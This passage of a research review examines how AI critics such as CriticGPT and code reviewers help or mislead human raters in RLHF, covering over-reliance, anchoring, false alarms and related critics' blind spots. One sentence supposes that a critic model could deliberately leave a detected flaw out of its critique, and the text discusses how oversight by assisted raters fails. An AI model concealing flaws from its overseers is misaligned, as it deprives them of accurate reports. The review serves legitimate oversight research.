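McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons, in order of importance, why unassisted contractors missed so many bugs: they wrote fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the planted bugs were hard to find. A critic can easily help with the first problem by suggesting more places to look. It helps less with the second, because a contractor who doesn't know a library may also be unable to tell whether a comment about it is correct.

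One sample shows how hard it can be to tell a real error from a false alarm. CriticGPT reviewed code that a person had written to encrypt and decrypt text. It complained that the code imported an encryption library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library, and that it discarded a tag that would reveal tampering with the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of CriticGPT's comments on this code is a false alarm, but they don't say which. The two complaints sound equally serious, and most raters would have to look them up. OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after seeing problems that a critic has invented.

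### Answers that a rater had called flawless

Natural bugs that a rater has already caught are typically easier for people to find than planted ones, and they provide little evidence about the flaws that raters miss. To look for missed flaws, McAleese and colleagues went back to answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". CriticGPT was trained on code, but most of the answers it reviewed here didn't contain any.

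CriticGPT wrote one critique of each "flawless" answer. When it claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

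The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, while the 6% covers answers called flawless in general, so the critic did not necessarily make raters four times as likely to catch a flaw. Suppose CriticGPT reported a problem in 250 out of 1,000 answers. Contractors would then downgrade 60 of them, as many as in a second reading of all 1,000 without the critic. If it reported a problem in 500 answers, they would downgrade 120. McAleese and colleagues don't report how many answers CriticGPT flagged.

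The two checks also involved different tasks, because contractors with a critique judged whether a specific complaint was justified, while the others read the answer afresh. Any contractor who believed a false alarm would have raised the 24% figure, and nobody checked the downgraded answers against an independent standard. A fairer test would take only the answers that CriticGPT flagged, assign them at random to raters with and without the critique, and have experts decide which downgrades were correct.

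The audit still found hundreds of apparent errors in answers that OpenAI had recorded as perfect. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques had high scores from the reward model, contractors found more real problems and encountered fewer false alarms. A developer could therefore also use a critic to choose which answers to review again, even if the reviewer never sees the critique.

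### Choosing the better of two answers

Raters in RLHF usually have to choose the better of two answers, and a longer list of flaws doesn't always help them choose. If a critic adds two valid complaints about each answer, the rater may know more about both and still prefer the same one. Both OpenAI teams tried to test directly whether critics improve this choice, and the results were discouraging.

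Saunders and colleagues asked individual raters to compare summaries and used the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as the correct answer. Human-written critiques improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, while the model's critiques produced a small improvement that could have been chance. Because such experiments needed much more work to detect any effect, the team dropped them and asked raters to list flaws instead.

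McAleese and colleagues used a better standard of correctness, the official tests for difficult programming competition problems. For each problem, they paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. Some also saw an AI critique of each solution, but the critiques didn't significantly change how often they chose correctly.

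The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage. ChatGPT rarely solved such hard problems, so they had to generate many attempts to find a correct one, while the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. The bugs in the failed solutions were too subtle for the critic to find. The experiment also used an early critic, without the search that made CriticGPT's critiques more thorough. A current critic might do much better, particularly if it could run the programs.

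These results still make it less clear that the main findings would lead to better training data. Contractors with CriticGPT wrote better critiques of code that contained a known bug, but a weaker version of the critic did not clearly help them identify the correct program. Neither team found a reliable improvement in the kind of judgment that RLHF uses most.

### When a comment is worth showing

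CriticGPT wasn't suitable for practical use, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The cost rule behind its successor, the Codex reviewer, which gives up some recall for precision, can be rewritten as a threshold. Let p be the probability that a comment is correct, S the time saved if it is, V the time needed to check it, and F the additional time lost to a false alarm. The comment is worth showing if

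p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth showing if its chance of being correct is above 15/70, or 21%, so the reviewer should report a serious bug even if the report is probably wrong. If a correct comment saves only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 15/20, or 75%. If it saves no more time than it takes to check, it isn't worth showing even when it is certain to be correct. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

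Programmers can choose a different balance by giving the reviewer written instructions, which range from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. More computing time for each review mostly reduced false alarms, at least on a set of bugs that people had already identified.

Mistakes have different consequences when a rater grades answers for training. A missed flaw may teach the model to repeat it, while a false alarm may teach the model to avoid something correct. These harms are hard to express in minutes, and they affect later users of the model rather than the rater. The saving in the formula would have to include them, which could justify showing raters comments that would annoy a programmer.

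Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, often with help from Codex, though the rate was somewhat lower for code that Codex had written. In early feedback, more than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. OpenAI also saw fewer cases in which accepted code later needed a bug fix. Trębacz and colleagues give no figures for this result and don't compare similar teams with and without the reviewer.

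The 52.7% figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision. A programmer may follow a trivial suggestion because that is quicker than arguing, believe a wrong one, or leave a real bug alone because it will never matter in practice. The figure doesn't measure recall either, since it doesn't count bugs that the reviewer failed to mention. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams might come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

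### AI comments in open-source projects

Data from outside OpenAI suggest that programmers reject most of what AI reviewers propose. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. The sixteen AI reviewers included GitHub Copilot and CodeRabbit, and nearly all the code they reviewed was written by people.

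The study measured how often programmers adopted the replacement code that reviewers suggested. A suggestion counted as adopted if a later change to the line in question made it more similar to the suggestion than to the original code, and if that change survived until the project accepted the pull request. By this measure, programmers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. For suggestions about defects alone, the rates were 16.7% and 53.7%.

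However, AI reviewers made many more suggestions than people did (88,011 compared with 25,673). Multiplying by the adoption rates gives about 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI reviewers and 14,500 from people, but programmers also had to deal with more than 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't adopt, compared with about 11,000 from people. For defects, AI reviewers made 33,019 suggestions and people only 616, so AI reviewers contributed far more adopted ones despite their low adoption rate. These counts exaggerate the difference in bugs found, since a person who notices a defect may describe it without writing replacement code.

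Rejection doesn't prove that a suggestion was wrong. A human reviewer often knows the project well and may have the power to refuse a change, which gives programmers another reason to follow their suggestions. The measure also misses cases where an AI reviewer identified a real bug but the programmer fixed it in a very different way. A broader measure, which included comments that later changes addressed without copying any suggested code, still showed a gap. When people reviewed code written by people, 47.6% of conversations led to a related change after the first round of comments, compared with 24.5% when an AI reviewed such code.

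These figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 52.7%, which comes from one company's programmers using a reviewer designed for high precision. But such a difference would matter. Under the cost rule, with values of 60, 5 and 10 minutes, a reviewer whose comments are right 52.7% of the time saves about 22 minutes per comment on average, while one whose comments are right 16.6% of the time loses about 3. This calculation is too harsh because it treats every rejected comment as wrong, so the true average for the open-source reviewers would be higher.

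AI comments may also take longer to check. Their readability scores averaged 43 to 44 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher means easier to read, compared with 67 to 73 for comments by people. More than 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended without a reply. A programmer loses little by ignoring a false alarm, but someone who gets used to ignoring comments will also ignore some that are right.

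Zhong and colleagues found that adopted suggestions from AI reviewers were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted suggestions from people. A suggestion can therefore fix a problem and still leave the program harder to maintain. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) summarises earlier research, in which AI comments with concrete code are more likely to lead to changes, and AI reviewers can reduce manual work but may also add comments without making reviews any faster.

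### False alarms when most answers are sound

A critic's false alarms do the most damage when few answers have real flaws. The tests of planted flaws and the tests of critiques written with CriticGPT both used answers with known flaws, but many answers in ordinary rating work may be sound.

Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers, of which 100 are flawed. A critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones, which gives 80 true flags and 180 false ones. Assume the raters accept 90% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones, and find no flaws by themselves. They will then downgrade 72 flawed answers and 36 sound ones. One third of the downgraded answers are therefore sound, even though the critic catches most flaws and the raters reject most false alarms.

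The result depends heavily on how many answers are flawed. If q is the share of flawed answers, the number of sound answers downgraded for each flawed one is

(1 − q)/q × (0.2 × 0.2)/(0.8 × 0.9)

The first fraction compares the number of sound and flawed answers, while the second compares their chances of a downgrade. With the same critic and raters, 1,000 answers would give the following results:

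| Flawed answers | True flags | False flags | Flawed answers downgraded | Sound answers downgraded | Sound share of downgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 360 | 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 72 | 36 | 33% |
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 14 | 39 | 73% |

A critic can therefore become less useful as the evaluated system improves, even if the critic gets no worse. When only 20 answers in 1,000 are flawed, the critic would have to flag fewer than 4% of sound answers, instead of 20%, to keep the share of downgraded answers that are sound at one third. More careful raters would also help. If they accepted only 10% of false flags in the middle case, they would downgrade 18 sound answers instead of 36, and the share would fall from 33% to 20%. Raters who rely too much on the critic, as they may when they are tired or unfamiliar with the subject, could accept far more than 20% of false flags.

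A test that uses only flawed answers can make a critic look better than it will be in use. If all 1,000 answers were flawed, raters could not mark down a sound one, however often the critic raised false alarms. Researchers can detect this problem only by including sound answers in the test and recording how often assisted raters mark them down.

### The missing test of a trained model

Helping raters is meant to produce a better model, but neither OpenAI experiment tested whether it does. Saunders and colleagues left training on assisted verdicts as a next step. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal test would compare a model trained on assisted contractors' verdicts with one trained on unassisted contractors' verdicts. They considered this too expensive and instead assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and a better model.

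They also say the assumption could fail because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce others, and a consistent bias can harm training. Suppose raters wrongly downgrade 36 sound answers for 36 unrelated reasons. The reward model would learn little from these scattered mistakes. The same number of mistakes would do more damage if raters made them because they believed a critic that kept objecting to functions that open files only for reading. The reward model could then learn to penalise such functions even where they are correct.

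In June 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate critics like CriticGPT into the process that collects ratings for its models. To measure the benefit, it would have to train two models that differ only in whether their raters had a critic, then compare them using program tests or expert checks. Asking raters with the same critic to choose the better model would not be enough, because one of the models would have been trained to please raters who use that critic.

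## How reading a critique changes a rater's verdict

A critique can mislead a rater even when most of its comments are true. Suppose a critic reviewing the "/safedir" function complains that it opens files only for reading, which is harmless, and misses the loophole that lets in "/safedir_old". The rater could then go wrong in three ways:

- Deference: the rater can't tell whether the complaint matters, assumes the critic knows Python better, and marks the code down.
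- Anchoring: the form already contains a suggested mark of 3 out of 7. The rater would have given 6 alone, finds 3 too harsh, and settles on 4.
- Directed attention: the rater checks the complaint, rightly rejects it, and approves the code without ever looking at the line that checks the path.

A remedy for one effect may do nothing for another. For example, hiding the suggested mark removes the anchor but doesn't prompt raters to do the path check. Experiments that compare a full critique with no critique can't separate the effects. The clearest evidence on deference comes from fact-checking studies in which researchers showed people some parts of an assistant's output and hid others.

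### Deference in a fact-checking experiment

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied how well people check facts with an AI assistant. The team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the team treated their majority verdict as the truth.

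The assistant splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out exact quotes, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. The team built it by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Pro on human-written examples, so it belonged to the same model family as the system whose sentences it checked. The experiment included no assistant from another developer, so it doesn't show whether people would have reacted differently to an unrelated one.

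To measure the assistant's confidence, the team ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and threw out badly formatted results, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the assistant's answer, and the share of runs that produced that verdict became its confidence. If 20 of 33 runs produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 61%.

Working alone, the assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Ordinary online raters without help were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). The assistant was much less accurate when its confidence was low, scoring 60.5% on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, compared with 71.3% for the human majority.

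Jain and colleagues therefore sent only those 280 sentences to people and accepted the assistant's verdict on the rest, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. Accuracy on the 280 sentences rose by 10.8 points, or about 30 more correct verdicts, which is 1.6% of all 1,918 sentences. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on a new set.

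They then tested whether the assistant could help people with the 280 sentences it found hard. Each group of about 70 raters worked either without help or with one of nine displays. Some displays showed only search results, while others added the selected quotes, the reasoning, the verdicts or the confidence. One showed two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
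|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts did much better than unaided raters when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than chance, although unaided raters got most of those sentences right. This over-reliance cancelled nearly all of the benefit, even though the interface had warned raters in several places that the assistant could be misleading. In a further test, offering a bonus for accurate work didn't reduce over-reliance.

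The quotes were the only display that helped raters when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotes made no clear difference, so the assistant's work in finding the relevant passages seems to have been useful even when its conclusion was false.

These figures also suggest how reliable an assistant must be before its conclusions are worth showing. Let a be the share of sentences on which it is right, and assume that raters react as they did in the table. Their accuracy, in percent, would be

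- 79.3a + 64(1 − a) with quotes only
- 86a + 45(1 − a) with reasoning and verdicts

The display with verdicts is more accurate than the other when a is above 74%. But above 76%, the assistant alone is more accurate than raters who see its verdicts, so showing everything is the best choice only in the narrow range between the two. The calculation is based on one group of raters and on difficult sentences, so the exact limits could easily be different elsewhere. Still, it shows why a display that makes people agree with a good assistant may add little, since people contribute most where they disagree with it.

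A critic could show the evidence before the judgement by presenting a failing test, with its input and output, without claiming that the bug is critical. For a summary, it could place a sentence next to the source passage that the sentence contradicts. The rater then has to do the reasoning, which takes time. Every display in the experiment made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them most. Some flaws also have no compact evidence. If a summary leaves out an important passage, the critic can't quote it without revealing its opinion that the passage mattered.

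The assistant also influences the rater through the evidence it selects. If it misses the one source that contradicts a sentence, the rater may see only evidence that supports the sentence. This selection did no measurable harm here, but the assistant had not been rewarded in training for misleading people.

Routing by confidence also leaves some errors unreviewed. The reported figures imply that the assistant was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences that never reached a person, which leaves about 125 errors. Even if people had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, the combined accuracy could not have exceeded about 93.5%. If a related assistant shares a false belief with the evaluated system and is highly confident in it, routing by confidence will keep that error from reaching people.

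### How practice changed the benefit

In a later round, Jain and colleagues gave the display with quotes to a larger group to take majority verdicts. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combined with the assistant's own verdicts on the rest, this gave an accuracy of 91.3%, two percentage points higher than routing with unaided raters.

Some of those two points may have come from practice, since the unaided raters had worked in the first round, while people from every earlier round could take part in the later one. A third round tested several displays and a new unaided group at the same time. Unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing reached 90.3% with unaided majorities and 90.5% with quotes.

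The complete display, which included the assistant's confidence, now lowered raters' scores. Individual raters scored 70.0% on the 280 sentences with it and 74.1% without help. Skilled raters have more correct opinions that the display can lead them to abandon. However, the study compared whole groups at different times rather than following individuals, so weaker raters may also have dropped out.

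These results are a problem for companies that grade models for training, because they often employ the same raters for months. A display tested on newcomers may not help, or may even do harm, once the raters know the job. Jain and colleagues recommend adapting the help as raters improve, which means repeating the experiment from time to time on answers whose correct verdicts are known.

### Arguments for both answers

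If one persuasive argument causes over-reliance, an argument for the other side might prevent it. When raters in the DeepMind study saw two opposed outputs, their accuracy no longer fell when the assistant was wrong or rose when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of raters without help, though the difference could be due to chance. The display contained twice as much text as the next longest, and raters may have ignored it. The assistant also had not been trained to argue for an assigned side.

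According to Jain and colleagues, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar trade-off. Explanations for both sides made people less likely to follow the assistant when it was wrong, but also when it was right. Retrieved passages avoided over-reliance.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested opposing arguments in a conversation with a model. They gave 192 online participants four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Each question had two possible answers. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when asked directly. Participants stated how likely they thought each answer was, questioned the model for as long as they wanted, and stated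 their probabilities again. Half first read the model's argument for each answer.

Participants scored 55% at first, barely better than guessing, and 71% after the conversation. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments.

The arguments did make people more cautious. The conversation raised the log-odds that participants gave to the model's answer by an average of 1.60 without the arguments and 1.07 with them. Someone who began at 50% would end at about 83% or 74%, respectively. This caution helped on questions the model got wrong, where participants with both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs replication.

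However, participants who had read both arguments had worse Brier scores, which measure how far stated probabilities lie from the truth. The model was right three times out of four, so an argument against it usually weakened a correct belief. Showing both sides is therefore most useful on questions where the model is often wrong. A developer could apply this to critics by having a second model defend each passage that the critic attacks, but the rater would have twice as much to read, and a persuasive defence of a real bug could lead the rater to approve it.

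Participants successfully overruled the model on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in the model's responses or combined information from several questions to reach the right answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong.

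### Growing more confident in a wrong answer

The participants in that experiment had no outside source to consult. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then searched the web for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

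Half of the participants also received a list of research questions to help them check the answer. GPT-4 wrote these too, so the model was guiding how participants checked its own claims. Participants with the guidance scored 73% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first wave of participants, the guided group did significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, which was smaller and whose participants were paid a bonus for each correct answer.

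Participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This happened with and without the guidance, so the guidance can't be the cause. Oddly, the guidance made participants move less towards the model's answer when it was right, but had no effect on how far they moved when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. In one question, for example, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in the verb, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 began by explaining the words for "At the funeral, I", which were the same in both.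 A participant could look those words up, find that GPT-4 had explained them correctly, and so trust its choice of verb more.

That would be a mistake in reasoning, as the rule for updating on evidence shows:

odds of A after the evidence = odds of A before × P(evidence if A is right) / P(evidence if B is right)

The shared words are not evidence for either option, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds should not change. A rater could make the same mistake with a critique by confirming that the quoted line exists and that the library it uses has the stated name, then counting this as evidence that the line contains a bug.

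Confirmation bias is one possible explanation. Another is that the web itself is misleading on some difficult questions, so even an open-minded search could strengthen belief in a wrong answer. To separate the two, researchers would have to assign some people at random to do the same research without seeing the model's answer first. The study included ten people who worked without AI, but it did not assign them at random. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 assisted participants. Their scores varied much more, from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat every assisted participant. With only ten people, the difference in spread could be luck. Alternatively, seeing the model's answer may have pulled both strong and weak researchers in the assisted group towards the model's own score of 75%.

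Earlier work had given more reason for optimism. Bowman and colleagues found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered wrongly (5.6). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Conversation length made no difference on a reading-comprehension task.

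The transcripts suggest that participants answered from memory when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 70% right, independently of what the person knows. The pair would then score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%, better than the model alone, without the person judging any arguments. With a model that gets 95% right, the pair would score 96.5%, and the person's contribution would fall from 9 points to 1.5. The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way, since hard questions also lead to longer conversations and more errors, but they weaken the claim that cross-examination produced the gain.

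Someone who relies on this rule doesn't need to evaluate the assistant. The rule works when raters know things the critic doesn't, but critics are meant for cases where raters know too little.

### Anchoring on a suggested verdict

Deference depends on what a rater thinks of the assistant, but anchoring can happen without any such opinion, because people start from the suggested answer and adjust it too little.

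Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied label suggestions for a task that requires interpretation. Their 410 annotators read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston, on topics such as vaccination, and marked the themes in each excerpt. Some worked without help. Others saw a model's suggested labels as a line of text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or saw them already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

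Annotators adopted the models' suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. They didn't work any faster, but they felt more confident. When the researchers graded the models against the assisted labels, the models scored significantly higher than they did against labels from unaided annotators. The scores rose because the suggestions had moved the labels closer to the models' own answers, not because the models had improved.

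A majority vote can magnify a critique's influence on raters. Suppose each of five raters has a 40% chance of choosing a certain label. At least three of them will choose it 32% of the time. If a critique raises each rater's chance to 60%, the label wins a majority 68% of the time. Voting reduces the effect of errors that raters make independently, but it magnifies an influence they all share. A developer who adds raters to counter a critic's influence could therefore strengthen it if they all see the same critique.

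These labels have no objectively right answer, so the annotators may have accepted suggestions because they found them sensible. The experiment shows that suggestions change verdicts, but it can't distinguish anchoring from reasonable agreement.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 annotators a task with right answers. The annotators looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for a particular year and type of emission, "according to the AI", and annotators had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures by hand to control the errors.

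Half of the annotators had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. The extra work made them reject fewer figures. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. A form that already contains a critique, like the one contractors used with CriticGPT, also makes some verdicts easier than others. Deleting a false alarm takes a moment, while adding a flaw that the critic missed means finding it and writing a comment. A developer could make the effort more equal by asking raters for a short reason whenever they accept a comment, but that would slow them down when the comment is good.

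People who had expressed a favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct figures. Choosing only sceptical raters would mean fewer missed errors but more false alarms. Later verdicts didn't depend on whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which suggests that annotators didn't quickly learn how far to trust the assistant. Annotators caught 82% of figures with altered digits but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules for what counts as an emission. Every annotator saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without any.

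Recording the rater's own verdict before showing the critique is an obvious defence against anchoring. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which people over-relied on AI advice less when they had to decide before seeing it. However, in both studies by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave a probability first and still moved towards wrong answers. An initial verdict probably protects people only if they have some basis for it. The participants who questioned GPT-3.5 began close to chance, so they had little reason to defend their first guess.

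Asking raters for a verdict before they see the critique means they must first do the whole job unaided, but it lets the developer see what the critique changed. Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers whose true quality is known, and the critique leads them to correct 110 wrong verdicts and abandon 40 right ones. Comparing overall accuracy with and without the critique would show only the net gain of 70. With the first verdicts, the developer can also identify the 40 cases where the critique did harm. To limit the extra work, a developer could collect first verdicts for a random sample of answers and show raters the critique immediately for the rest.

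### Flaws outside the critique

A rater's list of flaws doesn't show that a critique directed the rater's attention. Every flaw on the list may be real, even though the rater never searched the rest of the work. In a controlled code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers kept to the places the AI had flagged.

That does no harm if the critic has flagged the right places. Whether it helps overall depends on four quantities. Let h be the chance that an unaided rater finds a given flaw, c the chance that the critic mentions it, and a the chance that the rater accepts the comment. Let s be the share of the rater's usual success that remains for flaws the critic doesn't mention. If s is 1, the rater searches as well as before, and if s is 0, the rater only reads the comments. The chance that an assisted rater reports the flaw is then

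ca + (1 − c)hs

Suppose raters working alone find 40% of flaws (h). With a critic's help, they report 90% of the flaws it mentions (a), but they find the flaws it misses at only a quarter of their unaided rate (s), or 10%. If the critic mentions 60% of flaws, assisted raters report 58% of all flaws, so their total rises even though they find fewer of the flaws the critic misses.

If the critic mentions only 20% of flaws, raters catch 26% in total, fewer than the 40% they would catch without it. The critic helps here only if it mentions more than 37.5% of the flaws. This matters for a critic that resembles the evaluated system. Suppose it mentions 60% of planted flaws but only 20% of those the system made by itself. A test with planted flaws would show raters improving from 40% to 58%, but in actual use the critic would lower their detection rate to 26%. To detect this, researchers would have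 to compare raters with and without a critique on natural flaws that the critique leaves out.

A critic could try to widen the search by suggesting more places to look. Recchia and colleagues tried this with guidance that gave people questions to investigate but no additional verdict. Experts thought only about 40% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. For the Lojban sentence, the two most urgent questions were about the verbs, which was the right place to look. The next was whether "At the funeral, I" had the right translation, and no answer to it could help anyone choose. The researchers suspect that the list may have divided participants' attention between their own ideas and the model's.

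Another way to limit the critic's influence is to have one person check the critique and another give the grade. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose a similar separation for scientific conferences, where human reviewers, some of them using AI, criticise papers and recommend whether to accept them. Before a critique could lead to a recommendation, someone other than its writer would have to check whether the evidence supports it. They worry that an early judgement may anchor later ones before anyone corrects it. They argue for organising reviews this way but do not measure how well the separation works.

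The first rater would check each of the AI critic's comments against the answer and pass on only those that are correct. The second would grade the answer without seeing the rejected comments, the critic's tone or any suggested mark. Fewer false alarms would reach the person whose verdict trains the model, but the developer would have to pay two people for each answer. The second rater would still start from the places the critic flagged. To find flaws elsewhere, someone has to read the answer without the critique.

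## Which flaws a related critic can see and which it misses

Raters who work from a critique may never look for the flaws it leaves out, so it matters which flaws a critic tends to miss. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, and argued that a critic that shares weights with the evaluated system is a good choice. A possible objection is that a model that understood a flaw could have avoided it.

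### The case for training one model in both roles

Joint training is meant to let the critic detect the mistakes the answering side can detect and improve along with it, while a separate critic may fall behind. Saunders and colleagues tested this with five models of increasing capability. Labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in more than 30% of the best models', and the flaws in the better summaries were harder to criticise. The more capable models still wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often than the weaker models did of theirs, so their ability to criticise had grown faster than the difficulty of the task.

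The team was cautious about this result. The training examples contained more critiques of the larger models' summaries, although the researchers thought this made little difference. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition, and the researchers didn't know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. Labellers decided which summaries had flaws and which critiques helped, so the count missed any flaw that both the labellers and the model overlooked.

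The argument also assumes that the model knows enough to detect the flaws and that it states the ones it detects.

### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

People can often tell a cat from a dog in a photograph without being able to say how. A model might likewise recognise a poor summary and still fail to name what is wrong with it. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model using pairs of answers to the same question:

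- Generation (G) is the quality of an answer taken at random.
- Discrimination (D) is the quality of the answer chosen by the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether an answer has flaws. The model writes two answers, and the one less likely to be flawed by that score wins.
- Critique (C) is the quality of the answer chosen with the help of critiques. The model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

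The GD gap (D minus G) measures how well a model can tell its good answers from its poor ones. The GC gap (C minus G) measures how much its critiques help a person do the same. The CD gap (D minus C) measures what the model can detect but doesn't convey in its critiques.

All three use the same scale, which makes the gaps easy to calculate. Suppose a method picks the better of two answers with probability a. Now compare its choice with an answer drawn at random from the same pair. Half the time they are the same answer, which counts as half a win, and otherwise the choice wins with probability a. Its win rate is therefore

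0.25 + 0.5a

Choosing between the answers by coin toss gives a win rate of 50%, and always choosing the better one gives 75%. Suppose choosing by the yes-or-no score finds the better answer 80% of the time, and choosing by the critiques finds it 70% of the time. The win rates are then 65% and 60%, so the CD gap is 5 points. Comparing answers to the same question also prevents a model from scoring well just by recognising which questions are hard.

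On summaries, selecting answers by the models' yes-or-no scores gave better answers than selecting them by the models' critiques, and this CD gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models got better at criticising, but not at explaining what they could already detect. On the artificial tasks, the yes-or-no scores did better for a kind of logic puzzle, but critiques did better for addition and for questions about a text.

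The gap can be negative because the critiques are checked, while the model's yes-or-no score is not. For example, a model can guess that the third digit of a sum is wrong, and checking its critique then reveals whether the guess was right. On summaries, the gap was positive despite this advantage. When people saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, their choices improved but still seemed to fall short of the model's own score.

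Writing style may explain part of the gap. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries often had problems, and so mark down an answer without having found a flaw to report. The people who judged the summaries also missed flaws, so the measured gap is only as reliable as their judgement.

A model could in principle also leave out a flaw on purpose, and the measured gap would look the same.

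An unrelated critic may also detect more flaws than it explains, so the CD gap isn't unique to related critics. But the gap weakens the argument for joint training, which shows at most that the critic has the knowledge to find a flaw, not that its critique will mention the flaw. When the yes-or-no score suggests that an answer is flawed but the critique contains only nitpicks, a developer could still have a person read the whole answer.

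### Slips and misconceptions

A slip is an error that a model makes despite having the knowledge to recognise it. The loophole in the "/safedir" function was probably a slip, because GPT-4 wrote the function and CriticGPT, a model from the same family, explained what was wrong. A misconception is an error caused by a gap or mistake in the model's knowledge. In JavaScript, for example, the months of a date run from 0 to 11. A model that treated them as running from 1 to 12 would write code that is off by a month. If the same model reviewed the code, it would miss the error because the code would match its own mistaken assumption.

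A critic trained jointly with the system being rated has a good chance of catching that system's slips, but joint training doesn't help it catch misconceptions. An unrelated critic may recognize a misconception, but only if its own training didn't leave it with the same false belief. How often two models share a false belief depends on how much the errors of different models overlap.

### How far the errors of different models overlap

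Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because good models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how far agreement exceeds chance:

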